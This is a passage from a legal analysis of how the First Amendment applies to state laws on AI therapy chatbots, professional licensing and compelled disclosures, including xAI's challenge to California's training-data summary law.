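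The trial court dismissed Upsolve's complaint on 5 March 2026, and Upsolve planned a new appeal, according to its *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's earlier appeal on 30 March, the day before it decided *Chiles*. The case is back at the Second Circuit. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, the main question there is whether New York must produce evidence that Upsolve's advice harms anyone. In another brief supporting Upsolve, the Cato Institute (2026) argues that New York has alternatives to a ban and that the trial court's reasoning endangers speech in other licensed professions.

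Hines, the Texas vet, eventually won. Texas forbids vets to advise on an animal they have not examined in person. IMLA's *Equal protection veterinarians must physically examine animals before telemedicine advice* (2020) explains how the Fifth Circuit dropped its old theory after *NIFLA*. In an earlier case about surveying, the court had held that judges must ask whether a licensing rule regulates only speech, restricts speech incidentally while regulating non-expressive professional conduct, or regulates only such conduct. It sent Hines's case back for the trial judge to apply that test. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that Texas was regulating his speech directly and that the rule failed even intermediate scrutiny. According to the Institute for Justice, neither wrong advice nor harm to an animal had prompted Texas to act. The state also had no equivalent rule for doctors who advised human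 patients remotely.

Michael Jones, a drone photographer in North Carolina, lost his challenge to the state's licensing requirement for surveyors. He wanted to sell aerial pictures with basic location information, but the state's surveying board told him he needed a surveyor's licence. According to the *Petition for Rehearing* (2026), which the Institute for Justice filed for him, he may give customers an aerial photograph but commits a crime if he adds a scale bar. To get the licence, he would have to work under a surveyor for nine years.

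In May 2024 the Fourth Circuit ruled that the board had not violated Jones's free-speech rights (Robertson, 2024). To decide whether the law was aimed at speech or at professional conduct, the court considered factors including whether the speech has economic, legal, safety or health consequences, whether it takes place in a traditionally public space, and whether the state is trying to suppress unpopular views. The court concluded that the law regulated conduct, and it applied a looser test than ordinary intermediate scrutiny.

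That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Chiles*. The Institute for Justice points out that Chiles's sessions were private and had consequences for health, so two of the three factors would have favoured Colorado. Jones also sought only to give people information, since the dispute was not about how he flew his drone. But the Fourth Circuit's result is still possible after *Chiles*, because Jones's case involved no viewpoint discrimination and a court that followed Kagan's suggestion could use a milder test.

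On 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Jones's appeal and Texas's appeal against Hines. The Institute for Justice (2026) said the refusal in Hines's case "cements" protection for online advice, while MG+M thought the refusal in Jones's case showed reluctance to test licensing laws against the First Amendment. Neither reading is reliable, because a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent and the Court left in place one ruling for a speaker and one against on the same day. Jones's petition for rehearing was still pending in mid-June, according to MG+M.

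These rulings bind courts in some states, but not in Illinois, Nevada or California. In August 2025 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, ruled in *Richwine v. Matuszak* for a woman who helps families plan for death and home funerals without a funeral director's licence. It observed that courts had applied the distinction between speech and conduct inconsistently, particularly in licensing cases. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and California, had relied on the treatment theory that *Chiles* rejected.

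### Illinois: a ban on a service

The constitutional argument over a law on AI and health care depends heavily on what the law regulates. A state might protect a title by barring chatbots from calling themselves psychologists. It might also require a qualification, ban a service, or forbid a message, such as the claim that a program can treat depression.

Under Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through internet-based AI. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

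The ban does not depend on deception, so a company whose program provided therapy would violate the Act even if every screen told users that they were talking to an unlicensed program. The state can describe this as a rule about qualifications, but the description fits awkwardly. An unlicensed counsellor can study and obtain a licence, while software could never qualify, however well it performed in clinical trials, because only an individual can be a licensed professional under the Act.

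If a chatbot's replies are speech, *Chiles* makes it hard for Illinois to argue that the service is conduct, because it consists of words. The Act also looks content based, since it applies to a conversation about panic attacks but not to one about tax returns. The Act does not favour one school of therapy over another, so Kagan's concurrence would be very important to its defence.

The Act's exceptions make that defence harder. Religious leaders may provide explicitly faith-based counselling if they do not present it as clinical therapy. People who have lived with a mental health condition or addiction may offer "peer support", which includes encouragement and guidance without clinical intervention. A challenger could argue that Illinois lets untrained people say much of what it forbids a program to say to someone in distress, and that the state favours religious advice over secular advice.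 Illinois would reply that it exempted these groups because they do not offer treatment and because people have long turned to them for comfort.

The Act also exempts publicly available self-help and educational material if it does not "purport to offer" therapy. Suppose someone tells a general-purpose chatbot that she has woken in a panic every night since her divorce, and asks what to do. If the chatbot suggests a breathing exercise and some changes to her routine, it may be providing a service to improve her mental health. Its developer would call the answer self-help material. A book containing the same exercise would clearly qualify for the exemption, but the chatbot has chosen the advice for her. Investment advice raises the same problem about personalised answers.

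Licensed therapists face separate limits. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent if a session is recorded or transcribed. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, talk therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". They must review and approve any treatment plan drafted by AI before using it.

A therapist could challenge the ban on letting AI talk to clients without proving that a machine has rights, because she is clearly a speaker herself. She could argue that a program following her instructions between sessions is one of the ways she communicates. The state would answer that a program composing its own replies is not passing on her words. The rule about detecting emotions is easier to defend as a rule about conduct, because a program can analyse a client's voice without saying anything.

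### Nevada: a service, a title and a message

Nevada's AB 406 came into force on 1 July 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). It regulates a service, a title and a message in separate provisions, with a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids:

- providing an AI system that is "specifically programmed" to offer what would count as professional mental health care if a human provided it;
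- presenting an AI system, or any character it plays, as a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or similar professional;
- stating or implying that an AI system "is capable of providing" professional mental health care, or that users can obtain such care by talking to it.

Nevada's ban on AI therapy is narrower than Illinois's because it covers only systems programmed to provide therapy. It applies to an app built to treat anxiety, but probably not to a general-purpose chatbot that sometimes answers questions about anxiety. The First Amendment objection to the two bans is otherwise much the same.

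The rule about capability is the most vulnerable part of the law. It forbids a message that might be true. If a careful trial showed that an app treated mild depression as well as counsellors did, its maker could not tell Nevadans the app was capable of providing that care. The maker could still say the app was incapable of providing it, so the rule arguably favours one side of a question that researchers are studying. The rule also covers "any representation or statement" by an AI provider, not only advertisements. Read literally, it would apply to a company's research paper.

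Nevada could defend the rule as a ban on misleading advertising. Its definition of professional care refers to services that human providers typically give within their authorised scope of practice, so the state might argue that no program can provide "professional" care. Every claim that a program can provide such care would then be false, but only because of the legislature's definition. A court would be more likely to uphold the rule against a company that sold an untested app as a replacement for treatment.

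Nevada also bars licensed providers from using AI to provide care directly to patients, though they may use it for administrative tasks. Public schools may not use AI to perform the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. The rule for schools raises few First Amendment problems, because a state can decide how its own schools deliver services.

### California: a false impression

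California's more limited law, *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), prohibits words in an AI system's "advertising or functionality" that indicate or imply that a human with a health care licence is providing the advice. It does not restrict the advice itself. The law also lets licensing boards enforce existing rules on professional titles against companies that develop or deploy AI, and it treats each use of a prohibited term as a separate violation. It became operative on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*.

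California already prohibited false advertising and false claims to hold a licence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that the bill was meant to make it "crystal clear" that these laws apply to AI. The bill's author gave the example of a "nurse advice" chat box, saying people should be able to trust that a licensed human nurse is behind it. The committee knew of no opposition, and the Assembly had passed the bill 79–0.

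Most uses of this law should survive a First Amendment challenge. A company that tells customers they are consulting a licensed doctor, when they are talking to software, is misleading them about what it sells. Courts do not protect misleading commercial speech. The claim also differs from the bare falsehood in *Alvarez*, because people rely on a medical licence when deciding whether to follow advice or pay for it.

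Two uses are harder to defend. A user writing a novel might ask a chatbot to play a psychiatrist who mentions having a medical degree. The law has no express exception for fiction, though a court could hold that such a scene doesn't imply that a real psychiatrist is present. Customers would arguably understand from the name "AI Doctor" that no human doctor is involved, so a product with that name might not violate the rule against implying that there is one. But a licensing board could argue that the name violates an older rule reserving the title "doctor", and the company would answer that nobody was deceived.

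### A false licence and honest advice

Suppose a chatbot says it is a licensed psychologist with twelve years of experience. It recommends an ordinary technique from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a person writes down a frightening thought and lists the evidence for and against it. Another chatbot, built to help people with anxiety, recommends the same technique but says that it is a computer program and not a therapist.

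California forbids a chatbot from falsely introducing itself as a therapist but does not restrict one that is honest about what it is. Nevada forbids the false introduction if the developer knowingly caused or programmed it, and also forbids an honest chatbot if its company specifically programmed it to provide professional care. Illinois probably bars both chatbots as unlicensed therapy, unless the honest one counts as self-help material.

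The state can punish a chatbot's false claim to have credentials without judging its therapeutic technique, because the harm comes from users trusting credentials that do not exist. To ban a chatbot that is honest about what it is, the state has to argue that this honesty is not enough to protect users. That argument has some merit, since a person in severe distress may ignore a disclaimer, and a technique that helps with ordinary worry could be a poor response to psychosis. But the ban would restrict useful information because some listeners may misuse it, and courts usually want evidence before they allow that.

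California's law would be evidence against the broader bans in Illinois and Nevada. Under strict scrutiny, those states would have to explain why a ban on false credentials, perhaps combined with a duty to refer people in danger to human help, would not work. Under intermediate scrutiny, they could reject that milder approach but would still have to show that unlicensed AI therapy causes real harm and that their bans are not much broader than necessary.

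### The case for the bans, and the objections

Supporters of the bans argue that therapy requires someone who can notice danger and take responsibility for a mistake. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's social workers' association (NASW-NV), says that AI platforms were flooding the market with "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. A licensing board can suspend a counsellor who repeatedly gives dangerous advice, but it has no comparable control over a model.

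In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Hernandez compares AI therapy to a patient with stomach pain being diagnosed by someone pretending to have medical training. Her comparison supports a law like California's better than a complete ban, because she is objecting to the pretence. The California committee wrote that AI systems lack the judgment needed to assess symptoms properly, consider a patient's history and account for interactions between conditions. That objection also applies to chatbots that aren't presented as having medical training. But how far it is true will vary between systems and change as they improve, so it is a better reason to test products than to ban them all permanently.

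The main objection to the bans is that they keep people from help they want. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could prematurely deny its residents a safe and effective treatment. Some residents cannot afford a therapist or would have to wait months to see one, and without an app they may get no treatment. These residents could also assert their own right to receive the advice. Upsolve makes a similar argument about people who cannot find a lawyer.

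Nevada's law may also push people towards less suitable products. It bans an app designed for anxiety and perhaps tested on patients, but allows a general-purpose chatbot that people use for the same problem. That weakens the state's claim that the ban protects users. Illinois avoids this difficulty if its Act covers general-purpose chatbots, but the Act would then restrict a vast number of ordinary conversations about grief, stress and loneliness.

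A state could reduce these problems by licensing AI systems instead of excluding them. It could require clinical testing before a company sold a program as treatment for a named disorder, and leave other conversations about mental health unregulated. Such a law would still burden speech, and developers could challenge its advance-approval requirement as a prior restraint. But it would give them a way to qualify for a license, and it would resemble the licensing laws Gorsuch described much more closely than Illinois's ban does.

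## Disclosures that government may require of a business

Instead of banning or licensing an AI product, a state can require the company to publish information about it. Since January 2026, for example, California has required AI developers to post summaries of the data they used to train their models. Such a law compels speech, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny when the government tells someone what to say. But courts treat most product information as commercial speech and apply one of two less demanding tests to it, which is why the government can require companies to print ingredients on food and interest rates on loan offers.

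### The two tests

The stricter test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980). During the fuel shortage of 1973, New York banned electric utilities from advertising to promote the use of electricity, and it kept the ban after the shortage ended. A court applying the test first asks whether the commercial speech is misleading or concerns unlawful activity, because a state may ban such speech outright. If it is neither, the state must show that it has a substantial interest, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the law is no more extensive than necessary. The Supreme Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest and that less advertising would probably reduce demand, but it found the ban more extensive than necessary because it also stopped utilities from promoting heat pumps and other devices that could save electricity.

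In 1989 the Court said that the test's last requirement calls only for a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose. In 1993 it made clear that the state needs evidence of a real problem. It ruled against Florida's ban on accountants approaching potential business clients in person because the state had no evidence that the practice led to fraud or pressure.

Zauderer review is easier for the state to pass and applies only to required disclosures. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, ran a newspaper advertisement offering to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement said that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but not that they might still owe costs, such as court charges. Few readers would have known that lawyers distinguish costs from fees. Ohio reprimanded him, and in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985),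 the Supreme Court upheld the reprimand for that omission but overturned the parts that punished him for soliciting clients and for printing a drawing of the device.

The Court reasoned that commercial speech earns its protection mainly by informing customers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving facts out. Requiring a few more words was also a milder measure than banning the advertisement. A disclosure law passes Zauderer review if it meets these conditions:

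- The required statement concerns commercial speech.
- It is "purely factual and uncontroversial".
- It is reasonably related to the government's interest, which in Zauderer's case was preventing deception.
- It is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

In practice, the tests differ mostly in how much the state has to prove. Under Central Hudson, the state must show that the disclosure will help and justify the amount of disclosure it demands, while Zauderer usually requires only a reasonable connection between the disclosure and the state's purpose. Courts disagree about when each test applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain. Some use Zauderer whenever a law compels commercial speech and keep Central Hudson for laws that restrict it. Others start with Central Hudson and, if the law survives, don't decide whether Zauderer would have applied. Businesses that challenge disclosure laws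 want Zauderer limited to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements, which remains a minority view.

### The two clinic notices in *NIFLA*

Lawyers paid little attention to the word "uncontroversial" until 2018, when the Supreme Court decided *NIFLA*, the case in which it also rejected a separate category of professional speech. The case concerned a California law that required notices from clinics for pregnant women, many of them run by opponents of abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and give a telephone number. Unlicensed clinics had to say that the state had not licensed them as medical facilities and that no licensed medical provider supervised their services.

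The Court ruled against both notices, five to four. It held that Zauderer review did not cover the licensed clinics' notice, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because one of those services was abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice failed even intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted to inform low-income women, but it had exempted most of the community clinics that treated them, and it could have run its own advertisements.

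The unlicensed clinics' notice was factual and concerned the clinics themselves. The Court did not decide whether Zauderer review applied, because the notice would have failed it anyway. California had no evidence that women mistook these clinics for licensed ones. The law also required the notice in every advertisement, so a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as thirteen languages.

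*NIFLA* left it unclear whether only the stated fact must be uncontroversial, or its subject as well. Nobody disputed that California paid for abortions, so the Court cannot have meant only that the fact must be beyond dispute. If a true statement no longer qualifies for the easier test because people argue about its subject, an AI developer could object to almost any disclosure that touches on copyright, bias or jobs. But the majority added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Justice Breyer, dissenting, doubted that judges could tell which disclosures this covered. Lower courts have since had to decide that for disclosures about phones, weedkiller, soft drinks and cigarettes.

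### Reasons other than preventing deception

Governments often want people to have information even when no seller has misled them. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), meat companies challenged a federal rule that required labels to show where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. They argued that Zauderer review was for deceptive advertising, and that leaving an animal's origin off a label deceives nobody. The full D.C. Circuit upheld the rule under Zauderer, citing the long history of origin labels, shoppers' wish to choose food by country, and the usefulness of the information during a food poisoning outbreak. Other appeals courts also accept purposes beyond preventing deception, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief defending California's training data law. One of those courts upheld labels telling buyers that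 a lamp contains mercury and how to dispose of it.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, agreed that the meat labels were lawful but wanted a firmer limit. He did not think consumers' curiosity alone could justify a required disclosure, because there would then be "no end to the information that states could require manufacturers to disclose". xAI relies on that passage in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a Supreme Court case about drug prices. Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court, so his view could matter a good deal if the justices take up the question.

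Requiring a business to disclose some facts about an AI system easily meets even Kavanaugh's standard. For example, a pharmacist who asks a chatbot about drug interactions needs to know whether its training data ended before a recent recall. It is less clear how a customer would use the number of data points in a dataset.

### When the science is in dispute

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has upheld a required warning that was literally true but may suggest a danger that scientists dispute. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a trade group challenged a city ordinance that required shops to tell customers that carrying a mobile phone in a trouser or shirt pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. Applying *Zauderer*, the court reasoned that the guidelines existed, that a phone carried that way could exceed them, and that retailers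 did not have to take sides in a "heated political controversy". A dissenting judge thought that customers would conclude that phones in pockets were unsafe.

*National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) concerned glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. California requires a warning on products containing chemicals that it lists as causing cancer, and it had listed glyphosate after the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and several foreign regulators had concluded otherwise. California offered a softer warning that described the disagreement, but the majority held that even this version conveyed that glyphosate was dangerous, so *Zauderer* review did not apply. The warning failed the *Central Hudson* test, partly because the state could publish its own opinion without making sellers print it.

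These decisions are not easy to reconcile. Each warning was literally accurate, and each would have alarmed some customers. The best distinction is that Berkeley's notice compared a product with a published standard, whereas the glyphosate warning repeated a conclusion about harm that most regulators had rejected. A state law requiring a developer to publish its model's score on a named test of medical knowledge would therefore be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one requiring the developer to say that the model was unsafe for patients.

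Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may, without saying so, be treating disclosures that imply a product is harmful differently from those that only tell users how it works. That distinction explains the glyphosate case but not the Berkeley cell phone case, and it explains cigarette warnings even less.

### Size, pictures and repetition

A required disclosure can violate the First Amendment by taking up too much space, even if it is true and uncontroversial. San Francisco required advertisements for sugary drinks to carry a warning about obesity, diabetes and tooth decay in a box that filled at least a fifth of the advertisement. In *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement was unduly burdensome. The city could not justify a box that large, because its own evidence suggested that one half the size would work.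 The majority did not need to decide whether the warning was accurate.

In 2020, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule requiring new warnings on the top half of the front and back of cigarette packs, each with a realistic colour picture. One showed a woman with a large tumour on her neck, and another showed feet with missing toes. In *R J Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2024), the tobacco companies argued that the pictures were meant to disgust people. The Fifth Circuit said that a picture can provoke strong feelings and still be factual. It read each picture together with the words beside it, found that they showed real effects of smoking, and upheld the rule under Zauderer. In 2012, the D.C. Circuit had rejected an earlier set of pictures, including one of a crying woman that conveyed very little about what smoking does to the body. The Supreme Court declined to review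 the Fifth Circuit's decision, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, reads the refusal as leaving the ordinary understanding of Zauderer in place.

San Francisco lost in court when it required a health warning to fill a fifth of each advertisement for sugary drinks, but the FDA won with warnings that fill half of a cigarette pack. Much of the difference lies in the evidence, because the harm from smoking is among the best-established facts in medicine. The rulings also don't set a percentage that a legislature can safely adopt.

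Repeating a disclosure many times can also be a burden. A 2021 Florida law required large social media platforms to send users a detailed explanation each time they removed a post. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit applied Zauderer and held that this requirement was probably unduly burdensome, because platforms remove enormous numbers of posts and could owe heavy damages for each inadequate explanation. A law that required a developer to give a written explanation each time its chatbot declined to answer would be open to the same objection.

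### Reports about harmful content

In the cases discussed so far, the courts assumed that the required disclosures were commercial speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held in two cases that the disclosures at issue were not, and AI companies now base their challenges to disclosure laws on those decisions.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law, AB 587. It required large social media companies to report to the state, for publication, whether their rules covered hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, how they defined those terms, and how they enforced the rules. The law did not require them to remove anything or to have such rules at all. A trial judge treated the reports as factual disclosures and refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports would reveal a company's opinions about contested speech, not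 just the terms on which it offers a service. One of its examples, quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, was whether a platform considers a post repeating slogans from campus protests to be hate speech. The court said that writing such beliefs into a policy does not turn statements about them into commercial speech.

Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and the reporting requirement failed it. The court left room for a narrower law by saying that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies "may be commercial speech", a point that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology stresses in its brief. A state can probably make a company publish the rules it already has, but it cannot easily make the company sort them under headings that the state chose because they are controversial.

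The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to write a report before offering a new service that children were likely to use. The report had to assess the risk that the service's design would expose children to harmful material and include a plan for reducing that risk. A company cannot write such a report without deciding which material harms children. The court held that the law made businesses give opinions on that question and pushed them to act as censors for the state, although California described it as a rule about product design. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer filters voluntarily. California's promise to keep the reports confidential did not change the result.

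These rulings would apply fairly directly to some AI laws. If a state required a developer to report how its chatbot handles "misinformation" about vaccines, the developer would have to say what it counts as misinformation, just as X Corp. would have had to. A law requiring the developer to post its existing usage policy would be much easier to defend.

### California's training data summaries

The main AI case on compelled disclosure concerns AB 2013, a 2024 California law. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even free of charge, to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material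 or personal information, when the developer collected them, and whether and why the developer cleaned them. The law applies to systems released since January 2022. Sokhansanj notes that the law has no penalty clause, so the state's attorney general would probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries instead. OpenAI's groups its data into a few broad sources, such as public material, partners' data, information from users and synthetic data, and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI has posted a similarly general one.

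#### Judge Bernal's ruling

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He first considered whether the summaries were commercial speech. They do not propose a sale, but under Ninth Circuit precedent commercial speech also includes disclosures that inform the parties to "actual or potential" transactions. Bernal thought the summaries required by AB 2013 did so because people could use them to choose between models. Someone with medical questions, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

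xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to expose supposed bias in training data and so to influence what models say, and it pointed to a passage about bias in the legislative record. Bernal answered that the passage came from a labour group that supported the bill. Neither the text of the law nor any legislator's statement that xAI had cited said the same. Some customers might avoid a model because they suspected political bias in its data, he acknowledged, but they were entitled to choose on that basis.

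Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied Central Hudson instead of Zauderer because the Supreme Court had rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 does not concern advertising. That choice is hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that Zauderer review is not limited to preventing deception. As a trial judge in California, Bernal had to follow that holding even if the Supreme Court might later reject it.

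Under Central Hudson, Bernal said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he left open the possibility that evidence might show the opposite, or show that the law requires more than is needed for its purpose. He also noted that customers' curiosity is generally not a substantial interest by itself. He therefore warned that xAI might still win, though it had not yet shown that it was likely to.

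Once a challenger shows that a law burdens speech, the government normally has to justify the law, even at the preliminary stage. If nobody could yet tell from the evidence whether AB 2013 demanded too much, the judge arguably should have counted that uncertainty against California.

The state also faces a tradeoff, which Bernal's ruling only hints at, between informing customers and limiting the burden on developers. If a summary as general as OpenAI's is enough, developers can comply easily, but customers may learn almost nothing. An illustrator can't tell whether a model was trained on her drawings from a statement that the company used public material. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful but would strengthen xAI's complaint about the burden. California has not said how much detail it expects.

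#### The arguments on appeal

xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. It argues that the right not to speak covers facts as well as opinions, and that a company's wish to keep its methods from rivals is a good reason for silence. Commercial speech, in its view, is speech that proposes a transaction, and a company that would prefer to say nothing is not proposing anything. It adds that the Supreme Court has used the Central Hudson test only for laws that restrict commercial speech and never for laws that compel it.

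xAI also warns that the state's theory has no stopping point. Shoppers would love to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or how many hours a junior banker at Goldman Sachs works. If a wish to correct an imbalance of information is enough, a state could demand all of it. This is the company's best argument, and at the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information would end.

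MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help people decide which model to use. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state also claims an important interest in transparency for the public. The state's supporters compare the summaries to the ingredient list on a food packet. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out that xAI's lawyers made the same comparison in February, while arguing that the company's training data is a trade secret.

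The group answers the point about silence well. Drug makers would rather not list side effects, and food companies would rather not mention saturated fat. If a company's reluctance made a disclosure non-commercial, hardly any required label would count as commercial speech. The group also points out that xAI quoted selectively. xAI cites a 2001 Supreme Court decision as having "defined" commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, but the Court wrote "usually defined". *Central Hudson* described commercial speech more broadly, as expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience.

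The two sides also disagree about *X Corp.* xAI says that AB 2013, like the law in that case, makes a company explain its views, pointing in particular to the requirement to state the purpose of any data cleaning. xAI's opponents reply that nobody argues about why developers clean data. But a developer may remove racist posts or sources it considers unreliable, as well as duplicates and broken files, and its reasons for removing the posts or sources could resemble the opinions that the court protected in *X Corp.* The other required disclosures, such as when data was collected and whether the company bought a dataset, are far from being opinions.

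The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting California, an unexpected position for a group that exists to defend free speech. The institute argues that AI companies control information the public needs, and that disclosure lets people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". The reference to citizens may not help California in court. The more lenient tests depend on whether a disclosure informs buyers, and a disclosure looks less like information for buyers the more it serves public debate.

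xAI has two further claims outside the First Amendment, that the law is too vague and that it takes trade secrets without compensation. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* observes that a win on either would threaten other transparency laws much less than a broad free speech ruling. It also quotes a lawyer for the state's supporters who thinks xAI will probably lose. Even the intermediate test, however, would give companies firmer grounds to sue over later laws than Zauderer would.

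The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court, but developers must still post their summaries.

#### The climate ruling

Nine days before that hearing, another panel of the same court decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about California's climate disclosure laws. Its opinion is the best available guide to how xAI's appeal may go. Business groups had challenged two laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires companies with more than $500 million to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) called the result a partial victory for the businesses.

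A Ninth Circuit panel let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the panel reasoned that the reports are commercial speech because they state facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors, and that they "function like product warnings in capital markets". It also reasoned that no company has to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The panel applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the Zauderer test would have been enough, and it credited studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

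By contrast, the panel held that reports on emissions by a company's suppliers and customers were not commercial speech, because a company does not control those emissions and often has to estimate them from industry averages. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail. It reached the same result on the climate risk reports because it saw the predictions and judgments in them as value-laden opinions on a disputed political subject. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that a company writing such a report would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect its plans.

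Most of AB 2013 looks like the part of the climate laws that survived, because a developer knows where and when it got its data, and the data is an input to its own product. xAI could argue that the copyright status of billions of web pages is a fact about other people's work that a developer can only estimate, much as a manufacturer estimates its suppliers' emissions. But the developer chose to copy those pages, and the law requires it to disclose only whether the datasets include protected material.

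The decision was split and preliminary, and either side could ask a larger panel to rehear it. Unless one does, the judges in xAI's case have to follow the decision. They will probably treat most of the summaries as commercial speech and may, like the climate panel, avoid choosing between Central Hudson and Zauderer.

#### The Supreme Court's chance to step in

The Supreme Court may change the rules before xAI's case ends. In *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the drug industry has asked it to reverse a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision that Bernal relied on. That decision applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to give the state a narrative explanation of all the major factors behind certain price increases. The state publishes much of what the companies report. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, one of the questions is whether a reporting law passes intermediate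 scrutiny merely because it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product.

In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Law360, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, says the Court hears roughly 70% to 75% of the cases in which it makes such a request. Morgan works for a legal foundation that sides with the drug companies.

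AB 2013 could survive a win for the industry. Oregon's requirement to explain a price makes a company describe its own reasoning, while the training data summary required by AB 2013 consists mostly of facts. The Court could strike down Oregon's requirement on that ground and still let states require ordinary product information. If it instead held that only advertisements and similar offers count as commercial speech, California would have to satisfy strict scrutiny to defend AB 2013, and many other states would have to do the same for older disclosure laws unrelated to AI.

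### Published safety frameworks

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Requiring a company to publish a framework it already follows should be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, because it resembles requiring a company to post its existing terms of service. A requirement to report which tests the company ran on its own model, and the results, should be fairly safe too. Any duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is the most vulnerable part, because the developer must predict uncertain events using the state's definition of a catastrophe, as companies had to do in the climate risk reports. The states can answer that a developer is assessing a product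 it built and controls, and that it largely chooses its own methods and thresholds. SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj notes, while AB 2013 does not expressly allow this. If a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, but the state would still have to show that nothing less restrictive of speech would work. In the climate case, the panel suggested that California could regulate emissions directly. A court might similarly tell a state to regulate dangerous models directly, which would restrict less speech but could cost developers far more than publishing a document.

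## Labels, reminders and warnings shown to users

Some of the notices that states require in the chat window give a plain fact, such as that the user is talking to software. Others direct the user to help or warn that the product may be harmful. A state can defend a plainly factual notice fairly easily under Zauderer review, but a notice becomes harder to defend the closer it comes to a judgment that people dispute.

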